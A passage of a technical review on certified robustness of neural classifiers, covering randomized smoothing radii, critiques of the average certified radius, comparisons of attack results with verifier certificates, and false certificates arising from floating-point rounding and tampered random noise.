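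Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can have larger certified radii. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and divides the noise's standard deviation by four. The larger image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise before its content disappears, which allows an ℓ2 radius four times as large. The ℓ∞ radius would stay the same, because √d is also four times as large. In practice, radii have not grown this much. Networks trained only on noisy images certify about 50% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although √d is seven times larger on ImageNet.

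Li and colleagues try to overcome the limit by measuring more than the class probabilities. They also run the network on a second kind of noise, usually one that leaves out the longest perturbations. The worst-case classifier in the proof has a flat boundary. If p_A is 0.6, this boundary is only 0.25σ from the image, so the classifier would also make many errors under the shorter perturbations. If sampling shows that the real network makes almost none, it cannot be the worst-case classifier, and a larger radius is possible.

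Li and colleagues prove that if the network makes no errors on the shorter noise and the noise has a particular shape, the ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d when d is large enough. For ImageNet's d this would be 7.8σ, twice what ordinary smoothing can certify with 100,000 samples, and the ℓ∞ radius would no longer shrink with image size. However, sampling can never confirm that a network makes no errors. Without that assumption, they still certified consistently larger radii than the standard method in their experiments, but the guaranteed growth with √d depends on it. Earlier attempts used the size of the smoothed classifier's gradient as the extra information and, according to Li and colleagues, needed many samples for little gain.

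Delattre and colleagues use the base classifier's Lipschitz constant near the image, which gives larger radii, especially when p_A is low. But they estimate the constant by searching for the steepest change, and the estimate is too low if the search misses it. For one network the estimate was 19, while multiplying the constants of its layers gave a proven upper bound of about 10 billion. They present the larger radii as a partial explanation of why smoothed classifiers withstand attacks beyond their certified radii, not as certificates.

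### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise a model by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as having a radius of zero. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against the radius, so it resembles the index that Scionis and colleagues propose for attack results. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten proposed a customised model and claimed to beat earlier work, and seven of those based the claim on the average radius, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

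Sun and colleagues prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. If the base classifier always returns the same class, the vote is unanimous, and the certified radius grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The average radius grows too, since the classifier is right on every image of that class. Raising σ has the same effect without more samples, because noise cannot change a constant answer. With σ = 10 and 100,000 samples, a classifier that always returns "cat" would have an average radius of 3.8 on CIFAR-10, while the best model in Sun and colleagues' comparison has 0.844. Papers usually compare models at the same σ, which prevents a model from scoring higher just because its σ is larger.

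The ranking can also depend on the number of samples. Suppose there are two equally common classes and σ is 1. One classifier always returns the same class, and the other gets every image right with p_A = 0.9. Their average radii are:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

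With more than 200 copies, the constant classifier always stays ahead, although it gets half the images wrong.

Easy images dominate the average certified radius because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds slightly more to the average than raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another. Raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing.

To show that this has influenced how researchers train models, Sun and colleagues set out to raise the average radius without aiming for robustness on all images. They discarded the training images with a low p_A after some initial training, gave more weight to images with large radii, and searched for noise that would fool the network on the easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, this raised the average slightly above that of CAT-RS, the best earlier method:

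| Training method | Average radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| The same, discarding hard images | 0.627 | 68.4% | 49.5% | 29.0% | 13.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| All three of Sun and colleagues' changes | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The last two methods have a much higher average certified radius than training on noisy images alone, but their accuracy at radius 0 is six to nine percentage points lower. Sun and colleagues point out that a face recognition system trained this way could have a high average radius and still never recognise some people.

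The second row complicates their argument, because discarding hard images barely lowered accuracy at radius 0 and raised it at every larger radius in the table. But at σ = 1.0, discarding them lowered accuracy at radius 0 from 51.5% to 46.8%. Discarding hard images may sometimes be a sensible way to train a network that cannot learn them under heavy noise. The average radius rises either way, so it can't show whether that is the case.

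Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When every model has the same number of samples and the same α, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing the best σ for each radius. When those settings differ, papers should report the distribution of p_A across the test images, estimated from about 100,000 samples per image, from which readers can calculate the radii for a smaller number of samples. One model is better than another if, for every threshold between 0.5 and 1, it has a larger share of correctly classified images with p_A above that threshold. Many pairs of models will have no winner by this standard. In the table above, CAT-RS does not beat training on noisy images alone, because it is better at radii of 0.5 and above but worse at radius 0.

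## Attack results and certificates compared on the same model

Running both an attack and a verifier on one model gives a range for its true robust accuracy. If a verifier certifies 60 of 100 test images, and the model still classifies 70 correctly under attack, the true robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. Ten images remain undecided because the attack found no adversarial example for them and the verifier could not prove that none exists.

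### Conditions for a valid comparison

The ordering C(ε) ≤ A(ε) ≤ Â(ε) holds because no attack within the budget can break an image that has a valid certificate. Published percentages can still violate this ordering if they come from different models, images, norms, budgets or denominators. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and of those 80, 55 stay correct under attack and 50 have certificates. Dividing the 50 by the 80 correct images gives 62.5%, which exceeds the 55% of all images that stay correct under attack only because the denominators differ.

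With randomised smoothing, it is easy to compare attack results on the base classifier with certificates for the smoothed classifier by mistake. These are different models, so an attack on the base classifier cannot contradict the certificate.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) compares attack results with certificates measured under different conditions. Its language models read the features of a network connection, such as packet sizes and port numbers, and label it as normal or as a type of attack. Li smooths them by adding noise only to the features an attacker controls. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 failed on 91.4% of the connections that the smoothed model had classified correctly. The model's certified accuracy was 67.5%, but that figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 and is a share of all connections.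 Li concedes that these differences partly determine which figure is higher.

Other figures in the study allow a rough correction. Assuming that the attack results belong to the models with the same certified accuracies, the smoothed models classify 79% of connections correctly on CIC-IDS-2018 and 88% on a second dataset, HIKARI-2021. An ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.187 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 0.05 on CIC-IDS-2018, where the attacker controls 14 features. The attacker controls 25 features on HIKARI-2021, so the radius there must be 0.25.

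| | CIC-IDS-2018 | HIKARI-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the attack, of those initially correct | 91.4% | 98.4% |
| Survived the attack, of all connections | about 72% | about 87% |
| Certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 | 67.5% | 81.7% |
| Certified for the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 | 55.0% | 65.0% |

The gaps are 24 and 17 points in Li's comparison and about 17 and 22 points in the corrected one. The corrected comparison is still inexact, because the attacked classifier uses 20 noisy copies for its vote and the certified one uses 200.

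*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also reports ℓ2 certificates alongside ℓ∞ attacks. The usual ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. The paper's best certified accuracy is 23.4% at a radius of 1.5 and 12.5% at 2.0, so its certificates would cover that budget on fewer than a quarter of the images.

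### Gaps measured with verifiers

Of the 99 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, only one, a five-layer network trained with CROWN-IBP, has a certified accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack and its certified accuracy is 32.24%. The difference is 40 of the 10,000 test images, which AutoAttack failed to break but the proof doesn't cover, so no future attack at this budget can lower the model's accuracy by more than 0.4 points. But its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%.

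Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack and a complete verifier on their AD-CERT networks and on the adversarially trained teachers those networks had learned to imitate.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT, MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| AD-CERT, MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
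| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| AD-CERT, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| AD-CERT, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |
| Teacher, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72 points |
| Teacher, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% | about 42 points |

On CIFAR-10, the gap for AD-CERT is wider at 2/255 than at 8/255, probably because certified training for a small budget restricts the network less, which leaves it more accurate but harder to verify. The zeros for the teachers are rough estimates from ten images.

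Small adversarially trained networks are easier to verify. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, write that complete verifiers often confirm strong robustness in networks trained against PGD, while common incomplete verifiers fail to certify some of the same images.

The top model on RobustBench has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, but no proved accuracy. It is still almost certainly more robust than the CROWN-IBP network. This would be false only if AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for at least 4,107 of the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly under attack. On ordinary adversarially trained models, later attacks have rarely found adversarial examples for more than about 40 images that AutoAttack missed.

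One model is provably more robust than another on a test set when its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. This is the case on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the AD-CERT network has a certified accuracy of 93.98% and its teacher has 93.83% under AutoAttack. No later attack or verifier can reverse that order. But the margin is only 15 images, so the teacher might still do better on new ones.

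More often the ranges overlap. Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST, using the same teacher and verifier for both. CC-DIST uses interval bounds and also trains a network to imitate the teacher's internal features.

| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | True robust accuracy, AD-CERT | True robust accuracy, CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% to 68.38% | 59.80% to 69.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% to 36.46% | 34.55% to 35.69% |
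| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% to 30.68% | 23.57% to 32.66% |

AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy in all three settings, but CC-DIST does better under AutoAttack at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. In those two settings, CC-DIST's range contains AD-CERT's, so either method may have produced the more robust network. At 8/255 the ranges overlap by only 0.09 points, and AD-CERT's network is very probably more robust. These results may be unfair to CC-DIST, because Melis and colleagues used the training settings they had chosen for AD-CERT. The original CC-DIST paper reported a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, almost five points higher than in this comparison.

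### Gaps measured on smoothed classifiers

Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed ImageNet classifier, with σ = 0.25, to see how far the true robust radii exceed the certified ones. For each correctly classified image with certified radius R, they used a version of PGD to search for an adversarial example. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so the true radius is at most twice the certified radius for those 53%. For the other 47%, the true radius may be larger, or the attack may have been too weak.

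The attack looked for an image whose noisy copies had a high average loss. Salman, Yang and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that this is the wrong objective, because the smoothed classifier depends on the vote, not the average loss. They instead average the network's probabilities over the noisy copies and compute the loss of that average.

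A small example with two classes and three noisy copies shows the difference. One perturbation leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.001, and another leaves it with 0.4 on every copy. The cross-entropy loss is −log p, so the results are:

| Perturbation | Average of the losses | Loss of the average probability | Votes for the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.001 | 2.31 | 0.42 | 2 of 3 |
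| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 of 3 |

The older objective scores the first perturbation higher because one badly misclassified copy dominates the average, even though this perturbation doesn't change the prediction. Salman and colleagues' objective scores the second higher, which does change the prediction. They estimated the gradient of their objective from up to 128 noisy copies and found that using more made little difference. They also tried an attack that doesn't require gradients from the network, but it was weak, probably because its estimates varied too much.

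When Salman and colleagues used their attack in adversarial training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 58%.

*Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) reports a much larger gap. They attacked smoothed classifiers on 200 ImageNet images with three black-box methods that use only the predicted class, allowing up to 2,000 queries per image. The perturbations they found were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

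This does not mean that the certificates are 30 times too small, because the attacks give only an upper bound on the robust radius. The 2,000 predicted classes provide little information about a boundary in 150,528 dimensions. Random votes also make the search harder, because a smoothed classifier can predict different classes for the same image near the decision boundary. All three attacks use binary search to find a point on that boundary, so the point they find can be inaccurate. One of the attacks then uses this point to estimate the boundary's direction.

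Maho and colleagues' results suggest that this matters, because the attacks needed larger perturbations when the classifier used fewer noisy copies. Using fewer copies makes the answers more random but does not move the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier, so any resulting increase in distance mainly reflects the attacks' difficulties.

The certificates also contribute to the ratio. At the σ = 0.05 noise level, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies can certify a radius of only 0.19. Another network was trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25, following Cohen and colleagues' recipe. On a network trained this way, their white-box attack succeeded within twice the certified radius on 53% of images.

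Maho and colleagues conclude that a few copies of the input with a little noise added are enough to hinder these attacks. That may help against an attacker who sees only labels, but a white-box attacker can average over the noise.

Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measured the gap for models that predict a number. Their main test model estimates the rotation of a handwritten digit, and the certificate guarantees that the smoothed estimate changes by no more than 10° within the radius. On 82 images, PGD needed perturbations 3.41 times as long as the certified radius on average. They left out 18 images on which PGD found no successful perturbation up to a distance of 5.0, so the average over all 100 would be higher. The model may be very robust on those 18 images, or the search may have got stuck.

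Zhang and Frank call this gap comparable to the one for classifiers, citing Cohen and colleagues for the claim that true radii are often at least twice the certified ones. But Cohen and colleagues' attack succeeded within twice the certified radius on most images, so the typical gap there is less than a factor of two.

PGD succeeded inside the certified radius on two of the 82 images, in one case at 39% of that radius, which disproves both certificates. Zhang and Frank attribute these failures to errors in the variance and gradient, which they estimate from noisy copies, and note that the 2% failure rate is below the 5% their confidence intervals allow. However, PGD can miss adversarial examples, so 2% is the minimum share of false certificates. Zhang and Frank also tested simple functions whose true radii can be computed. These tests are better evidence because no certificate exceeded the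 true radius, though they covered only ten points per function.

### What causes the gap

Earlier, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9 had a certified radius of 0.38 from 100 noisy copies and 0.64 from the exact probability. Suppose that its robust radius is 0.9 and that the best attack so far succeeds at 1.2. The gap between attack and certificate is

1.2 − 0.38 = (1.2 − 0.9) + (0.9 − 0.64) + (0.64 − 0.38).

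The gap between the certified radius of 0.38 and the attack result of 1.2 is 0.82, of which 0.30 is due to the weakness of the attack, 0.26 to the looseness of the proof and 0.26 to the small number of samples. A tester who knows only the two results cannot determine these contributions without further experiments that each change one factor and keep the model fixed.

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Sign that the suspicion is right |
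|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | Certify again with ten times as many noisy copies | The certified radius grows |
| Loose proof | Certify again with a tighter method | The certified radius grows |
| Weak attack | Add steps and restarts, or use a loss suited to the model | The attack succeeds at a shorter distance |

If a new attack changes nothing, the old attack may still have been too weak, because the new one may share its weakness. For an ordinary network, a complete verifier with enough time can settle each undecided image. It either finds an adversarial example, which shows that the attack was too weak, or proves that none exists, which shows that the earlier certificate was too loose. Complete verifiers are far too slow for this on large networks, and they cannot directly analyse a vote over random noise.

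Li attributes the wide gap between attack results and certificates to using only 200 noisy copies. But when Li used 1,000 copies, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 rose only from 67.5% to 68.1% on CIC-IDS-2018 and from 81.7% to 85.8% on HIKARI-2021. Most of the gap must have other causes, including the mismatched denominators and an attack that computes its perturbations on a different model.

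The number of copies matters much more at larger radii. On HIKARI-2021, the same model had a median certified radius of 0.456, the maximum possible with 200 copies at σ = 0.25. The vote must therefore have been unanimous for at least half of the certified connections. Their radii could have reached 0.62 with 1,000 copies.

Zhang and Frank computed two certificates, at the same noise level, for a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. One used the mean and variance of the model's noisy outputs, and the other also used the gradient. Adding the gradient raised the average certified radius from 1.65 to 2.15. Since the model was the same, the simpler certificate had underestimated its average robust radius by at least 0.5.

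In a more extreme example, Maleki and Adibi tested two small MNIST networks with 500 hidden neurons at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. One verifier used a linear relaxation and the other semidefinite programming, a tighter relaxation that took about five and a half hours per image. The reported percentages are all even, which suggests a sample of only 50 images.

| Network | Certified, linear relaxation | Certified, semidefinite relaxation | Upper bound from PGD |
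|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to limit its gradients | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Trained on linear bounds | 82% | 88% | 88% |

The linear verifier alone would leave 48% of the images undecided for the first network, nearly all because of a loose proof. The tighter verifier shrinks the gap between the attack result and the certificate to two percentage points. For the second network, the gap closes completely, so the true value on this sample is exactly 88%.

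### The argument for preferring certificates

Cohen and colleagues present certified defences as a way out of a "cat-and-mouse game" in which new attacks keep breaking defences that had seemed robust. The same reasoning can be used to argue that certified accuracy is a better measure of robustness than empirical robust accuracy. On this argument, a measure should not fall just because someone invents a better attack, since the model has not changed. Empirical robust accuracy falls when that happens, but certified accuracy does not.

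Empirical robust accuracy can overstate a model's true robustness, and by how much depends on the model. Attacks newer than AutoAttack have lowered the measured accuracy of some unusual defences by several percentage points, but have barely changed it for most plain adversarially trained models.

The premise about certified accuracy holds as long as the certificates are valid. Zhang and Frank's two broken certificates show that an attack can lower a certified result when the certificate is invalid. Attacks are therefore a useful check on certificates, although they cannot prove that one is valid.

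The premise about what a measure should do is the weakest. Empirical robust accuracy is an estimate, and an estimate should change when better evidence arrives. If a new attack lowers a score from 71% to 64%, the model's true robust accuracy was never above 64%, so the new figure is more accurate.

The same principle also counts against certificates. If a measure should not fall because of a better attack, it should presumably not rise because of a better proof. In Maleki and Adibi's table, changing the verifier raises the certified accuracy of one network from 42% to 88%. Their method, Cascading Robustness Verification, runs several verifiers in order of increasing computation and certifies an image as soon as one succeeds. (They call the resulting share "empirical robust accuracy", which elsewhere means the result of an attack.) In one test, a verifier that needs little computation certified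 14% of the images, one that needs more certified 22%, and both together certified 36%, with an upper bound of 48%.

Since 14 and 22 add up to 36, the two verifiers did not certify any of the same images. This is odd because a tighter relaxation should certify every image that a looser one does. Maleki and Adibi explain that the expensive solver often failed to converge. Certified accuracy can therefore depend on a solver's reliability and running time as well as on the model and the proof method.

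A defender of certificates can reply that the two kinds of error have different consequences. An attack result that overestimates robustness may lead someone to deploy a vulnerable model, while a certified accuracy that is too low may lead them to reject a good one, which is wasteful but usually less dangerous. The argument for certificates could therefore rest on a narrower premise, that people who rely on a robustness figure should not later find that it was too high. That argument works, but it shows only that certificates are better when overestimating robustness is the main danger.

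Another objection is that certified accuracy favors networks that are easy to verify. Melis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 teachers are 9 and 20 points more accurate than the AD-CERT networks on clean images and 4 and 5 points more accurate under AutoAttack, but their certified accuracy is about zero. On TinyImageNet, lowering the weight of the interval loss kept raising accuracy under AutoAttack even after certified accuracy had started to fall. A developer who chooses the weight by certified accuracy may therefore give up some real robustness.

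Networks that are easy to verify are worth building, because someone who needs a guarantee cannot use robustness that nobody can demonstrate. But that does not make certified accuracy a fair measure of how robust other networks are.

Maleki and Adibi reply differently, by using verifiers that are independent of the training method. Their linear verifier scores the network trained on linear bounds 40 points above the other network, while the semidefinite verifier scores both at 88%. Combining verifiers reduces this bias but cannot remove it, because an image stays uncertified if every verifier fails on it. They call the combination model-agnostic, which seems too strong because they tested it on two small networks. The objection still applies to large adversarially trained networks.

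### Ranking, acceptance and progress

For ranking models, a strong attack is usually the better measure. AutoAttack seems to overestimate the robust accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained models by a few tenths of a point, while a verifier can give two almost equally robust networks certified accuracies that differ by 40 points. The attack loses this advantage on defences that hinder it. Where certified accuracies exist, a table should give both figures, so that readers can see which differences between models are established.

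A buyer deciding whether to accept a model can reject it on attack results alone, but needs a certificate to confirm that it meets a robustness requirement. If the buyer requires a true robust accuracy of at least 65% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, AD-CERT qualifies in Melis and colleagues' comparison, with a certified accuracy of 65.20%. CC-DIST may or may not qualify, since its true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy of 59.80% and its accuracy under attack of 69.97%. If the buyer required 70%, the attack results would be enough to reject both models.

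If the buyer required 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, no model in the comparisons described earlier would provably meet the requirement. The highest certified accuracy is 40.39%, and the top RobustBench model, with 73.71% under AutoAttack, has no certificate. The buyer would have to lower the requirement or rely on accuracy under tested attacks, which doesn't rule out a stronger attack that would lower it further. Relying on tested attacks may be reasonable if errors would do little harm.

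Progress is hard to track because attacks and verifiers change along with the models. Better verifiers raise certified accuracy even if training methods don't change, and better attacks lower empirical robust accuracy even if models improve. Running current attacks and verifiers on older models separates the two effects. For example, if an old network's certified accuracy was 42% and a new network reaches 88% with a better verifier, the verifier could account for the entire rise. Testing the old network with the new verifier would show how much came from training.

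## What a certificate does not guarantee

A certificate proves that a model's answer stays the same for every input within the certified radius, but not that the answer is right. Testers know the correct labels, so they don't count certified wrong answers toward certified accuracy. Someone who uses the model on new images has no labels and can't tell the certified wrong answers from the certified correct ones.

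Certified predictions that are wrong can be counted from the figures in Murray (2026), *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. For a small CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, 46.12% of the test images had a certificate, but only 35.95% had both a certificate and a correct answer. The network misclassified the other 1,017 certified images (10.17% of the test set) without any attack, and they accounted for 22% of all certificates. On MNIST, where the network rarely errs, only 0.4% of certificates were for wrong answers.

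A certificate is still some evidence that the answer is right, at least for ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network was right on 78% of the images with a certificate and 40% of those without, but an attacker can create images for which this correlation does not hold.

### Certificates for altered images

The linear classifier used earlier gives the input (1, 0.5) a score of 5 and has a robust radius of 1 there. An attacker who moves the input 3 units straight across the decision boundary reaches (−0.8, −1.9), where the score is −10. The classification is now wrong, but its certified radius is 10/5 = 2, twice the original one. The certificate is valid because the original input is 3 units away, outside that radius.

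The same holds for any model. If an alteration changed the answer, the original input lies outside the altered input's certified radius. So if the attacker's change was smaller than that radius, the model would have given the original the same answer. This is useful only to someone who knows how large a change the attacker could make.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that a change can be large in norm and still hard for a person to notice. Their altered images received wrong labels together with valid certificates, and a small certified radius was not a dependable sign of tampering. For smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average radius was larger for altered images than for natural ones at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, it was about the same at the lowest noise level and clearly smaller at the other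 two, though they tried only ten target classes there.

### The charge of "security theater"

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security, meaning the appearance of protection without much of the substance. Their case rests on five premises:

1. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that changes the model's answer. This is the distance to an adversarial example only if the current answer is right.
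2. Clean and altered inputs can both have certificates, so having one does not show that nobody has tampered with the input.
3. A certificate covers only attackers who keep to its norm and radius, which real attackers need not do.
4. Published radii can inform an attacker, as Cullen, Liu and Montague (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, argued.
5. Words such as "certified" and "guarantee" lead people to expect general protection, so they may neglect other security measures.

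The premises about what a certificate proves seem right, but the one about people's expectations is a prediction. Cullen and colleagues name no organisation that dropped other safeguards because its model had certificates, and they describe certification research as still far from practical use. They mainly compare certification with differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee, and see a risk that companies will use such privacy guarantees as advertising.

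They discuss two objections. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. They accept this, but expect the false sense of safety to make developers complacent, which would outweigh the improvement. The second is that certification is a young field whose tools are meant for specialists, so public misunderstanding is a problem for later. They reply that specialists also need to know the limits, and that managers without technical training will read the word "guarantee" too.

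Defenders of certification have a better answer to the claim that certificates provide no inherent security. Suppose a model has a certified accuracy of 65% on a large test set, new images resemble the test images, and attackers stay within the budget. The model will then classify about 65% or more of the attacked images correctly, whatever the attackers do. Nobody can tell which answers are correct, but an operator can plan around the overall accuracy. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether attackers stay within the budget.

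Cullen and colleagues also suggest that the only reliable signal for a user is a missing certificate. This seems doubtful for hard tasks. Murray's CIFAR-10 network had no certificate for 54% of ordinary test images, so an alarm based on missing certificates would go off for more than half of them without any attack. On MNIST, it would go off for about 4% of images.

### One input, one norm, one radius

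Certificates for a test set do not cover new images, each of which needs its own certificate. A certificate also applies to only one norm, and converting it to another norm can shrink the radius to almost zero.

Everyday changes to an image often fall far outside the certified radius. If a CIFAR-10 image is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it sideways by one pixel turns one column of 32 pixels from black to white, or the reverse. This changes 96 colour values by the full range, an ℓ2 distance of √96 ≈ 9.8. Smoothing with σ = 1 and 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most 3.8, and the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. Small rotations have the same effect on sharp edges.

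A certificate against perturbed images does not cover tampering with the training data, because the proof starts from the finished weights. If an attacker has taught the model a wrong answer, the proof can certify that answer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) develops a separate certificate for changes to the training labels. Cullen and colleagues list hidden backdoors and model theft as further threats that ordinary certificates do not cover.

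### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating point, a format that keeps about seven significant digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in this format because it cannot store 2²⁴ + 1 exactly. The result is 1 with 64 bits, or with 32 bits if the computer does the subtraction first. Rounding can therefore change the network's output and make a verifier's result too large.

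Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for false certificates from a complete verifier. They took 32 certified images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and darkened each one until it was just short of losing its certificate. They then used the verifier to find the permitted perturbation that brought the network closest to an error, and tried tiny random changes around it. They repeated this with five standard ways of computing the same network, which round differently. In 82 of the 320 cases (16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10), they found an image within the budget that changed the network's answer, although the verifier had ruled this out.

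Jia and Rinard chose images at the limit of their certificates, so the 26% success rate does not estimate how often ordinary certificates are false. The incomplete verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds acted as a safety margin. That margin was not enough when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves.

Jia and Rinard argue that rounding errors can exceed any margin fixed in advance, particularly in a network that an attacker has built, so they reject verifying a budget of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 as a fix. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, reach the same conclusion about rounding in the computation of the radius itself. In some cases they could still find adversarial examples after subtracting 0.1 from the computed radius. They instead round every lower bound down and every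 upper bound up throughout the calculation.

Lipschitz certificates are conservative by design, so their margin might be large enough to cover rounding errors. Murray tested this with a certifier that computes in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from the network's arithmetic. Normally trained networks had false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search around the certified test images found none.

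The result changed when the attacker could set the weights. Murray added a large constant inside each network and subtracted its effect in the last layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel almost completely. But 32-bit numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.3 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125. The altered MNIST network had an accuracy of 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before, and 9,549 test images still had certificates. At least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 204 were false for Fashion-MNIST and at least 370 for CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the CIFAR-10 certificates.

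Murray's repair requires a larger gap between the top two scores, enough to cover the worst rounding error anywhere within the radius. A refined version reduces this allowance using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network. The table shows the share of test inputs that receive a certificate, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset, and EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

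| Test set | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Rounding covered, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The repaired method rejected every known false certificate and issued none at the standard radii for the rigged networks. It removes few certificates on most tasks, but on CIFAR-10 it removes more than half, and measurement restores only about half of those. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses about one point, so network size is not the cause. Murray attributes the difference to how large CIFAR-10 inputs are relative to the certified radius. Most of the lost CIFAR-10 certificates were probably true, since the search had found no false ones at that radius.

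Any such repair depends on knowing how the deployed computer does its arithmetic. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of additions, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. On parallel hardware, the order can vary between runs. Murray's proof assumes standard rounding after each operation, which some specialised chips do not use.

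### Rounding and random numbers in smoothing

Smoothing also has a rounding problem. The theorem assumes that noisy copies of two nearby images are hard to tell apart. But when a computer adds noise to a pixel value and rounds the sum, the last digits can reveal the original value.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a base classifier for a single pixel that exploits floating-point rounding. It subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the original noisy value. Practically all noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 do. Smoothing certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier's prediction changes at 0, which is only 0.82 away. They extended the method to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two classes. Every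 image had a certified radius of 3 and an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

Their repair draws the noisy pixel values directly from a list of whole colour steps, using probabilities computed to high precision. With the same noise reused for all images, certification took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.82 seconds without the repair. For an ordinary network with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0%, compared with 60.2% without it. Normal training had apparently not produced a network that exploits rounding. Since the repair barely changes running time or certified accuracy, there is little reason not to use it.

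The noise must also follow the distribution that the theorem assumes. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with a common random number generator so that the noise was lopsided, too concentrated or too spread out. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies each. In the most damaging version, the noise could only brighten pixels, so the vote included no darker copies. Among images that kept their predicted class, the certified radius more than doubled for 18% and rose by 50% to 100% for another 10%.

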